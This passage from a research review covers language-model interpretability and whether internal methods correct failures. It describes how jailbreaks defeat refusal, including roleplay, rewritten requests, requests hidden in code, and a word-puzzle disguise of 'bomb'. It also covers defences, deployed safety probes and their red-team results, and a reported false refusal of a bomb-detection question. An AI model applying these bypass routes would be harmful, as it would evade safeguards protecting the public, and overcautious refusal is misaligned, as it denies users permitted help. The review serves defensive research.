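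Strings with a larger share also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The pattern held even among attempts that had ended in refusal, so a large share is not just a by-product of success. This explains how the request loses its influence over the reply, but not what the string contributes instead, because the study measured only the size of the contribution.

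### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can also represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in a model's activations. Harmfulness can be read at the end of the user's request, and refusal at the tokens that open the reply.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these directions to compare three families of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and then diverge, so later layers can carry one signal without the other. The table shows their results at layer 27.

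| Type of attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewrites the request | suppressed | present | strong |
| Hides the request in computer code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

In the second row, the model answers even though the refusal signal is present, which should rarely happen if that signal largely determines whether the model refuses. This part of the study measured the signals without changing them, so it cannot show which change made an attack succeed.

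Chua and colleagues conclude from the last column that models recognise harmful content while writing it, even when they did not recognise the request as harmful. Their method may exaggerate this, because they defined the harm direction for replies as the difference between harmful and harmless replies, and measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked. The results do show that a model's vectors differ between harmful and harmless text as it writes, and a detector can use that difference.

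For roleplay attacks there is also causal evidence. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both in the same roleplay. Let $r$ be the average difference between the model's vectors for harmful and harmless requests when the user asks plainly, and $\delta$ the same difference under roleplay. The share of the original difference that survives is

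$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}.$$

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0.2 means a fifth of it remains. When roleplay overcame a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened at the tokens that open the reply. The difference weakened less there when the model still refused. Reversing selected internal changes at those opening tokens restored refusal.

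These results suggest that the model recognises the harm, but that this information has too little influence at the start of the reply. As with the edits that corrected arithmetic, the repair alone does not prove the explanation, but measurements at the request and at the start of the reply show that the loss occurs between those two points. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that one element of a roleplay could have little effect alone but a large effect when combined with others, so an attack's success may not be due to any single part.

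Earlier work had suggested that jailbreaks share a mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) derived a steering vector from one class of jailbreaks and found that it made other classes less effective. This result is compatible with the differences in the table and is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a vector that strengthens refusal could help against several attacks even if each weakened refusal in a different way.

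### A request recognised too late

Sometimes a model does not recognise that a request is harmful until it has begun to answer. Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces a jailbreak that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle and asked how to make whatever the puzzle spelled. The model solved the puzzle, began to answer, and refused only after finishing its first sentence.

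When a user asked directly how to make a bomb, the model refused at once. Features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activated more general features for harmful requests, which promoted a refusal.

In the disguised version, the model did not put the word "bomb" together internally before writing it. Separate features each promoted some of the letters, so there was nothing harmful for the model to recognise until the word appeared in its output.

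Even after writing the word, the model did not refuse immediately. The researchers suspected that it had represented a bomb and a request for instructions but had not combined them into a request to make a bomb. They tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature at that token, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply, which could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general, at any strength they tried, raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%. This difference supports their explanation, although they activated the "make a bomb" feature far above its normal level.

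Once the model had restated the request in its own words, the features for making a bomb became almost as active as they were for the direct question. But the model was now in the middle of a sentence and was more likely to finish it than to break off, so it refused when a new sentence began. The researchers predicted from this explanation that a reply without sentence breaks would delay the refusal further, and it did. The attribution graph could not show why the refusal features stayed so weak when the word "bomb" first appeared.

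Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the same request in another disguise, which the model refused. Surprisingly, the graph for this refusal contained no features specific to making a bomb. If the model was refusing regardless of the verb, it should also refuse a harmless question in the same disguise. The researchers tested this by asking how to detect a bomb, and the model replied that it did not provide advice about creating explosives.

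The model's tendency to write coherent sentences seems to have had the opposite effect here. After the model had written "I do not provide", the sentence had to end with something the model would refuse to provide. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, it ended the sentence with "bomb detection", which correctly described the question.

Tracing the circuit led researchers to a false refusal they had not been looking for, and ordinary tests of the model's answers confirmed it. The graph did not show the original cause, because most of the input to the harmful-request features came from error terms. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and both cases concern a few prompts in one older model.

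### Defences based on a mechanism

Of the defences discussed here, Ben-Tov and colleagues' is based most directly on a mechanism. If an attack string succeeds by dominating attention just before the reply, weakening the strongest attention links there should stop it. They selected the top 1% of the links from the user's text to the opening tokens and reduced each to a tenth of its strength. The method requires no training and does not need to identify which part of a prompt is the attack.

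The success rate of 1,500 attack prompts fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma2-2B, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on general knowledge and instruction-following fell by about two points at most. These tests might not detect an increase in false refusals.

The defence addresses only a fixed set of attacks of one kind. An attacker who knew about it could look for strings that spread their influence over more links. Handwritten jailbreaks dominate attention less, so the method may do less against them. Attackers can also use the same insight. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that strings optimised to dominate attention worked, on average, on 1.1 to 5 times as many requests.

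HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is based on the finding that attacks can separate the two signals. It fine-tunes a model so that both are active for harmful requests. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the model's vectors align with each direction, and let $m$ be the desired level. For a harmful request, training reduces

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

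If $m$ were 0.5 and a persona attack left the harm signal at 0.6 and the refusal signal at 0.1, the loss would be 0.4, because only the refusal signal is below $m$. For harmless requests, training pushes both signals down. The same rule applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that the model can still refuse if it detects a harmful request only after it has started answering. Other terms train explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

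Two older methods from 2024 also change a model's internal vectors during training. Circuit breakers push the vectors for harmful content away from those of the original model. (The name is unrelated to circuits in the interpretability sense.) Latent adversarial training disturbs the vectors so that the model learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. Neither method depends on an explanation of how a particular attack succeeds.

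Chua and colleagues compared HARC with circuit breakers and other methods. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks and the rate of false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: false refusals | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks | Qwen-2.5-7B: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
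| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend, a related method | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend stopped nearly every attack on Qwen, but it also made the model refuse every harmless question in the test. HARC was the only method that greatly reduced successful attacks on both Qwen and Llama without increasing false refusals on XSTest. On a second test of false refusals, it raised Llama's rate slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%. General abilities hardly changed.

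Ordinary fine-tuning used the same examples as HARC, so better data does not explain HARC's advantage. But it lacked the term that protects answers to harmless requests. That term may account for some of the reduction in false refusals, and this comparison cannot separate its effect from the effect of coupling the signals.

HARC is weakest against attacks hidden in code, which fits the explanation behind it. These attacks leave little harm signal before the reply, so training has little to strengthen. HARC cut their success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate fell from 69% to 24%, while the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

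HARC is still a fix for several known types of attack. Chua and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked and could adapt to it.

### Probes in deployed systems

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described defences that use probes to monitor their commercial models. The probes read vectors that the model has already computed, without changing the model, and the system can then block a request or reply that looks harmful.

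*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) improves a system that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier versions used separate language models to read conversations, which took a lot of compute. In the new version, a linear probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to a language model for a second check. The final score combines both results.

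The main difficulty in training the probe was that each label covered a whole exchange, while the probe had to judge the reply as Claude wrote it. Many harmful exchanges begin with harmless text, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, then weighted each position $t$ in training by

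$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. They set $\tau$ to 1, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. Training therefore concentrates on the text that looks most harmful. Probes that read every layer did best, letting through about 1.4% of attacks in a fixed set of around 7,000 exchanges.

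The next table compares four versions of the complete system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
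| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest benefit of adding the probe was that the system needed less compute, about one-eighth as much as the previous version and one-fortieth as much as the single classifier. The new system refused 0.05% of production queries, slightly more than either of the other two. That rate is an upper limit on false refusals, since some of the refused queries may have been harmful.

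Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. This is a much harder test than a fixed set of prompts, because the testers could adapt when an attack failed. They found one serious vulnerability, but no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. At the previous version's rate, they would be expected to find one or two serious vulnerabilities, so the test does not show that the probe made the system more secure. Paid testers had also found no attack that got the previous version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside that programme later did.

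*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell from legitimate security work, and an attacker can hide one in a very long prompt. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a few harmful tokens hardly affected the average. The researchers' preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed only 3%, although they had trained it on short prompts.

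They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger language model that they prompted to judge the same requests.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks using existing jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that a model had rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

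The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini. Sending Gemini the 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although these estimates are highly uncertain. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

The last row of the table shows how much protection the probe loses when attackers change their wording. This was a weak test of adaptation, because the other model rewrote each request only once and got no feedback. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

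### Whether the probes needed a circuit

Researchers trained both companies' probes on examples labelled harmful or harmless, without needing an account of how jailbreaks work. Their main improvements solved statistical problems, such as noisy scores and signals lost in long prompts. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, a program that writes and improves code with a language model, to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve selected designs by their error rates, without using any explanation of refusal, and the best performed about as well as the researchers' own.

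The probes depended on harm being readable from a model's activations, even when the model was about to comply. Interpretability researchers had developed linear probes and shown that they can read many properties from activations. The studies of HARC and roleplay, which appeared after both reports on probes, help explain why such a defence can work, because they found that the harm signal often remains in the activations when refusal fails.

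A better account of the mechanism could still help developers find a probe's blind spots. If code hides the harm in a request from the model, a probe that reads the model's vectors may miss it too, but a separate classifier might not, because it processes the text independently. In Anthropic's tests, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did, and combining a probe with a classifier worked especially well. These results fit the idea that the probe has different blind spots, but Cunningham and colleagues did not trace those blind spots to weak harm signals.

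A probe also protects only the system that runs it, because it doesn't make the model less likely to comply. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the probe. HARC changes the model's weights, so a downloaded copy keeps the protection, but Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to undo it.

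## Direct tests of whether internal methods correct errors

Most of the experiments on steering, patching and probes tested one method on the failure it was meant for. A few studies have compared several internal methods on the same errors, or compared them with random edits, prompting and fine-tuning. The internal methods usually fell short of their reputation, although some of the comparisons have serious flaws.

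### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues gave language models 400 short patient cases. A physician had written 200 of them, and the other 200 were real, anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public insurance programme. The models had to say whether each case contained a hazard that required action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Three physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign.

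Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its layer 23 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC (also called AUC) of 98.2%, which is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random benign one. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% from the 98.2% and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two percentages measure different things. In terms of accuracy, the probe was right on 96% of the cases and the model on 70%.

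The researchers then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

- Concept steering used another model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. The researchers set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to fixed values.
- For autoencoder steering, they trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's layer 14 and held 20 hazard features at the levels typical of hazards that the model had caught.
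- At layer 22, which they chose with the logit lens, they added the average vector for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones.
- At layer 23, which they chose with probes, they added the same kind of difference.

The table shows the best result they report for each method, with random concepts for comparison. The concept results cover only the physician-written cases.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
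|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Concept steering did no better than chance, and its best result oddly came from switching the hazard concepts off. At full strength, steering along the direction at layer 23 raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses and lost five hazards caught before, much like a random direction. At half strength, it caught a net ten more hazards, while a random direction caught a net six fewer. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at full strength.

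### How much the triage study shows

The study's scoring makes both the failure and the repair hard to interpret. A program counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase such as "call your doctor". It missed replies that gave the same advice in the third person, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better program, Qwen's detection rate was 73% before steering. Many of the 79 "missed" hazards were therefore not missed, and some of the 19 corrections may have been only changes in wording. The steering direction could have captured that difference in wording, since the researchers computed it from the program's labels. They also don't describe a separate set of cases for testing the direction.

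The main comparison also leaves out false alarms. A model that told everyone to call a doctor would correct every missed hazard and lose no correct detections, so it would get a perfect score.

The probe may also owe part of its success to how the researchers assembled the cases. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the physician-written half. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case hazardous and every other case safe would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of about 83%. The real probe did much better, but its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer it read, where the model has done little processing, so some of what looks like medical knowledge could be vocabulary and style.

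The autoencoder learned from only 62,662 token vectors, whereas developers usually train sparse autoencoders on billions. About 9% of its features were active on a typical token, a high share for a sparse autoencoder. Clamping its features changed no verdicts, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the edit may also have been too weak to matter. The zero in the table is therefore little evidence of how better autoencoders would perform.

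The study covers one task and two small models, and it does not compare its results with fine-tuning. It still supports the narrower conclusion that a direction can separate right from wrong outputs without being a good way to change them.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

It seems natural that finding the component responsible for a behaviour should tell developers what to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is now old. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer knows which city comes next. Restoring the original vectors around one layer $\ell$ then brings back some of the probability of "Seattle". The tracing score is the share that returns:

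$$T_\ell = \frac{p_{\text{restored at }\ell} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

In this example, the original probability was 0.923 and the noised probability was 0.001. If restoring a layer raised the noised probability to 0.46, the score would be about 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then tested whether edits work best at layers with high tracing scores, as they should if those scores mark where the model stores a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and rewrote each one at several layers, for instance to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They used ROME, a method that edits one MLP layer, which its inventors had chosen partly from average tracing results. Edits did not work better where tracing scores were higher. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing score and success was −0.13, and at most layers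 it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average success rate was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

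Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers add. Tracing shows where the information travels, which need not be where an intervention will work. It was still of some use for editing because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME's edits work better on average.

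Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse question, whether a successful edit shows that researchers have found the right place in the model. They re-examined inference-time intervention, which makes a model more truthful by steering a few attention heads. In Alpaca-7B, 16 of the 1,024 heads had been selected using probes. With the original steering vectors, steering these 16 heads worked far better than steering random sets of heads, so the result passed the usual control.

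The control was unfair because the original method used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors, so the vectors suited the chosen heads. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five worked as well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. A fair random control therefore needs an edit trained for the random components.

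### Training only the located parts

Some developers use localisation to decide which weights to train, hoping to change one ability without affecting the rest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this in Mistral-7B with tasks such as arithmetic. They found a circuit of 800 weight matrices for each task and trained only those, while trying to preserve the model's performance on a science quiz. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices with the same division between attention and MLP layers. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights.

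Chen and colleagues think the reason is that circuits change during training. Attention components changed roles a great deal, so a circuit found beforehand is soon out of date. Using the circuit found after a full training run gave much better results on arithmetic, but a developer can find that circuit only after doing the training.

MLP layers changed less, and localisation helped slightly when the goal was to remove knowledge. After training to forget hazardous biology, the model got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong with located components and 71.6% with random ones. It also scored slightly higher on the quiz with located components (45.7% versus 44.1%).

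It remains possible that location matters but current methods fail to find it. This is hard to check in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where its facts are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose where to store the facts. They taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Most of the weights were eligible to store these details, but training on each group could change only a random 5% of them, selected for that group. They then used existing methods to try to make the models forget some of the people.

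Each method was scored by the chance that it changed a random weight holding the details to be forgotten more than a random weight elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method did much better than 50%. SimNPO, the existing method that best suppressed the addresses, scored 51.5%. A simple method given the locations of the weights that held the addresses scored 91.5%, suppressed the addresses about as well, and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

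The method with the true locations also leaked the fewest addresses when the researchers tried to recover them by fine-tuning on other people's details. For phone numbers and driving licences, however, SimNPO resisted this attack equally well.

These results are compatible with Hase's. A developer who only wants a different answer can override a fact by editing any of many places in the model, but one who wants to delete the fact may need to find the weights that hold it. The advantage in LACUNA came from being told the location, not from finding it with an interpretability method. Ordinary training may also spread a fact so widely that there is no small set of weights to find.

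Some evidence suggests that better localisation can help. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) distinguishes components that take part in recalling a fact from those where an edit can remove it. It combines causal tracing with weight-transplant tests and reports that the MLP layers it selects are important for selectively removing a person's identity from models that handle images and text.

### Autoencoders and steering against a prompt

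Google DeepMind's disappointing test of sparse autoencoders was about detecting harmful requests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering, using two Gemma 2 chat models and 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer studied. For detection, a method had to recognise passages that contained a concept. For steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its reply to an unrelated instruction.

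Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for use of the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a perfect reply that never mentions the bridge gets nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
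| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

(LoRA trains small additions to a model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for detection and steering together.)

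Prompting steered the models much better than the other methods did, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, which makes the other detection scores less impressive. Choosing an autoencoder feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering, which suggests that the features' labels were not the only problem.

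AxBench tested methods for making a model mention a topic, not for correcting its errors. This task favours prompting because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "mention the bridge" is an easy one to follow. Telling a model to count letters correctly may not help if it can't count them.

Autoencoders have since done somewhat better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the features of existing Gemma autoencoders using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature that was often active in posts users had tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting.

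This shows that the original labels had limited autoencoders' performance, but the comparison with LoRA is only rough. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where it was measured on different concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, because prompting also did better on them. Their method also keeps only concepts that match a feature well, and a developer fixing a particular error can't choose the concept on that basis. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

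Autoencoders were competitive with other methods in at least one practical task. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code. No other method in that study gave better control without doing more harm to the model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues describe the same project, called Sieve, as promoting regular expressions to improve performance. In both accounts, the goal was to control one narrow, easily recognised habit. Autoencoders may be better suited to that than to correcting a failure with several causes.

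### Detecting, correcting and retraining

Researchers often leave it unclear what a developer should do with their findings. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop specifically on actionable interpretability drew this complaint from at least one reviewer. An internal finding could help detect an error, correct it while the model is running, or show developers what to retrain, but success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another.

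The linear probe in AxBench was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen point to a reason from older work on brain imaging, which is that the best direction for reading a signal may not be the direction in which the signal lies. Suppose that a model's vector is $(s + n,\; n)$, where $s$ is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated noise. A probe can recover $s$ perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But the concept changes only the first entry, so steering along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second, which may disturb something else. The difference between the average vectors with and without the concept is $(1, 0)$, which matches the change the concept makes. This fits the better steering score of the difference-of-averages method in the table, although even the right direction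 will have little effect if later layers don't use it.

Sometimes a detector makes steering unnecessary. The triage task had only two answers, so a system could report the probe's answer instead of the model's. The abstention policy built on the commit-abstain circuit works similarly, with a separate network deciding whether the model should answer. For an open-ended question, knowing that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one. If DeepSeek-V3 gives the wrong birthday, even a perfect detector can only flag the error. The system could then block the reply, as deployed jailbreak probes do, or send the case to a person, as Basu and colleagues suggest for triage.

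Retraining requires choosing which weights to change and what to teach the model. Internal methods have not helped much with choosing the weights. In Chen's arithmetic experiments, retraining randomly chosen components worked about as well as retraining the located ones, and in Garcia's counting experiments, retraining either attention or MLP layers could repair the model.

The evidence on what to teach is more encouraging. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2017 study that used influence functions to find mislabelled training examples and improve accuracy. Developers can also find out what to teach without internal analysis. Lee and colleagues describe models that could often judge whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only one of the two. Researchers discovered this shortcut by varying the inputs, and reduced the models' reliance on it by changing the data and the training method.

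HARC, the jailbreak defence, is probably the best example of using a finding about model internals to decide what to train. It trains recognition of harm and refusal to occur together, based on the finding that attacks can separate them. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may not come entirely from that finding.

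## Failures that newer models no longer show

Most of the studies that examined model internals used small or old models, and leading models have since stopped making some of the errors those studies explained. How useful the explanations still are depends partly on why the errors stopped.

### What still went wrong in 2026

According to Dataconomy (2025), ChatGPT still counted two r's in "strawberry" after the release of GPT-5.2 that December. Some months later, the software company Opper asked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same question, and all four answered three. But TechRadar reported that when ChatGPT's official account announced that it could pass the strawberry test, users got wrong answers by asking about "cranberry". In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) noted in June that Google's AI Overview, the summary above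 its search results, kept saying that "Google" contains p's.

These anecdotes don't show how often such errors occur. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured a related ability in 205 models. They asked each model to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas, and found the longest list it could usually count exactly. Every model whose limit they could establish lost count abruptly beyond it, and the median limit was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and the best model 627. The median was only 1.6 times higher in the newer group of models than in the older group, although the newer models could read about 80 times as much text.

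Whether newer models still fail at arithmetic depends on their access to tools. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have improved and often use tools for larger calculations, but still make mistakes. The five small open models in their study had no tools and solved between 25% and 61% of the multiplication problems. Those scores are weak evidence about leading models, but *AI-rithmetic* found in 2026 that frontier reasoning models still misaligned digits and mishandled carries in long sums.

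GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still had trouble with reversed facts when they could not reason in writing, but both are 2025 models, so this year's leading models may perform differently.

Failure to abstain is the clearest case of a persistent failure. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues cited large-scale evaluations in which even frontier models did not reliably abstain when a question had a false premise, lacked context or concerned an unknown future. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem.

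### Four ways for a failure to disappear

Claude's reply to the strawberry question gave the number of r's, spelled out the word and mentioned that the question had become famous. The reply alone does not show why the model got it right. Its internal mechanism may have improved, which is the only change that would remove the underlying fault. It may instead have worked out the answer in writing first or learned it from its training data. In other cases, a model relies on a tool such as a calculator.

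Stricter tests can help tell these apart. The table shows the expected result if only one explanation applied.

| Reason the failure disappeared | Old questions, no tools | Old questions, no tools or written steps | New questions, no tools or written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better internal mechanism | right | right | right |
| Written reasoning | right | wrong | wrong |
| A tool | wrong | wrong | wrong |
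| Test cases in the training data | right | right | wrong |

New test questions need to be chosen carefully. In a Google developer forum thread, *How many rs in strawberrry*, users reported that several Gemini 2.0 models answered three for this misspelling, which has four r's. The models may have memorised the answer, but one changed the word back to "strawberry" in its reply, so it may have read the extra r as a typo. "Cranberry" is a better test because it is a real word. It also has three r's, so a model that had learned to answer "three" to all such questions would have been right. ChatGPT got it wrong, so it had apparently learned something more specific to "strawberry".

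*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters could count the characters in English words and in random strings of matching length. The models had to return only the answer, and they are very unlikely to have memorised answers for the random strings. With reasoning mode off and four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 was right 69.8% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Tools, written steps and memorised answers can't easily explain this improvement, so the larger models probably have a better internal mechanism for the task.

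A better mechanism can still fail on harder questions, so the new questions should include some. Larni and colleagues asked models for the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best model was exactly right only 6.75% of the time.

Training on test cases can also teach a model something more general. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to count one letter, then tested it on three letters in 7,790 other words. The table gives the error rates.

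| Letter used for fine-tuning | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| r | 0.7% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| a | 8.4% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| m | 5.3% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

The model improved on words outside the training set, so it had not just memorised words. Training it to count r also nearly eliminated errors on m but barely reduced errors on a. A developer who tested only r and m would have thought that the model had learned to count letters in general.

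New questions about reversed facts should use invented people. Zhu and colleagues found that training on both orders of a fact largely removes reversal failures, and newer models have probably read the famous Mary Lee Pfeiffer example in both orders because many articles about the reversal curse mention it. The answer to the reversed question must also follow from the original fact, as Jeon and colleagues point out. A model that has learned that Bob is a doctor should not answer "Bob" whenever someone asks for a doctor's name.

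### With and without written steps

To test how much written reasoning helps models count, Dai and Fan compared each of 77 models with its reasoning mode on and off, after checking that the setting took effect. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero.

Researchers explain that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to a place in the text. A model following a chain of pointers can write down its current position, but in a row of identical a's, a note such as "20 so far" does not show which a was the twentieth. On tasks whose running value could be written down, three models handled loads up to several times their counting limits. Written reasoning therefore plausibly explains why some failures have disappeared, but it is not a general explanation. It can also lower accuracy. Larni and colleagues found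 that Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on.

### Reasons to study a failure that has gone

Researchers can compare an open model that fails with a later or larger one that doesn't, as long as someone still has a copy of the older model. Venkatesh found one such pair for the list of ten apples. When spaces separated the words, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, while Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. Researchers could look for what the larger model does differently. It may not have learned to count in general, because it failed a related test that required it to detect an anomaly in the list.

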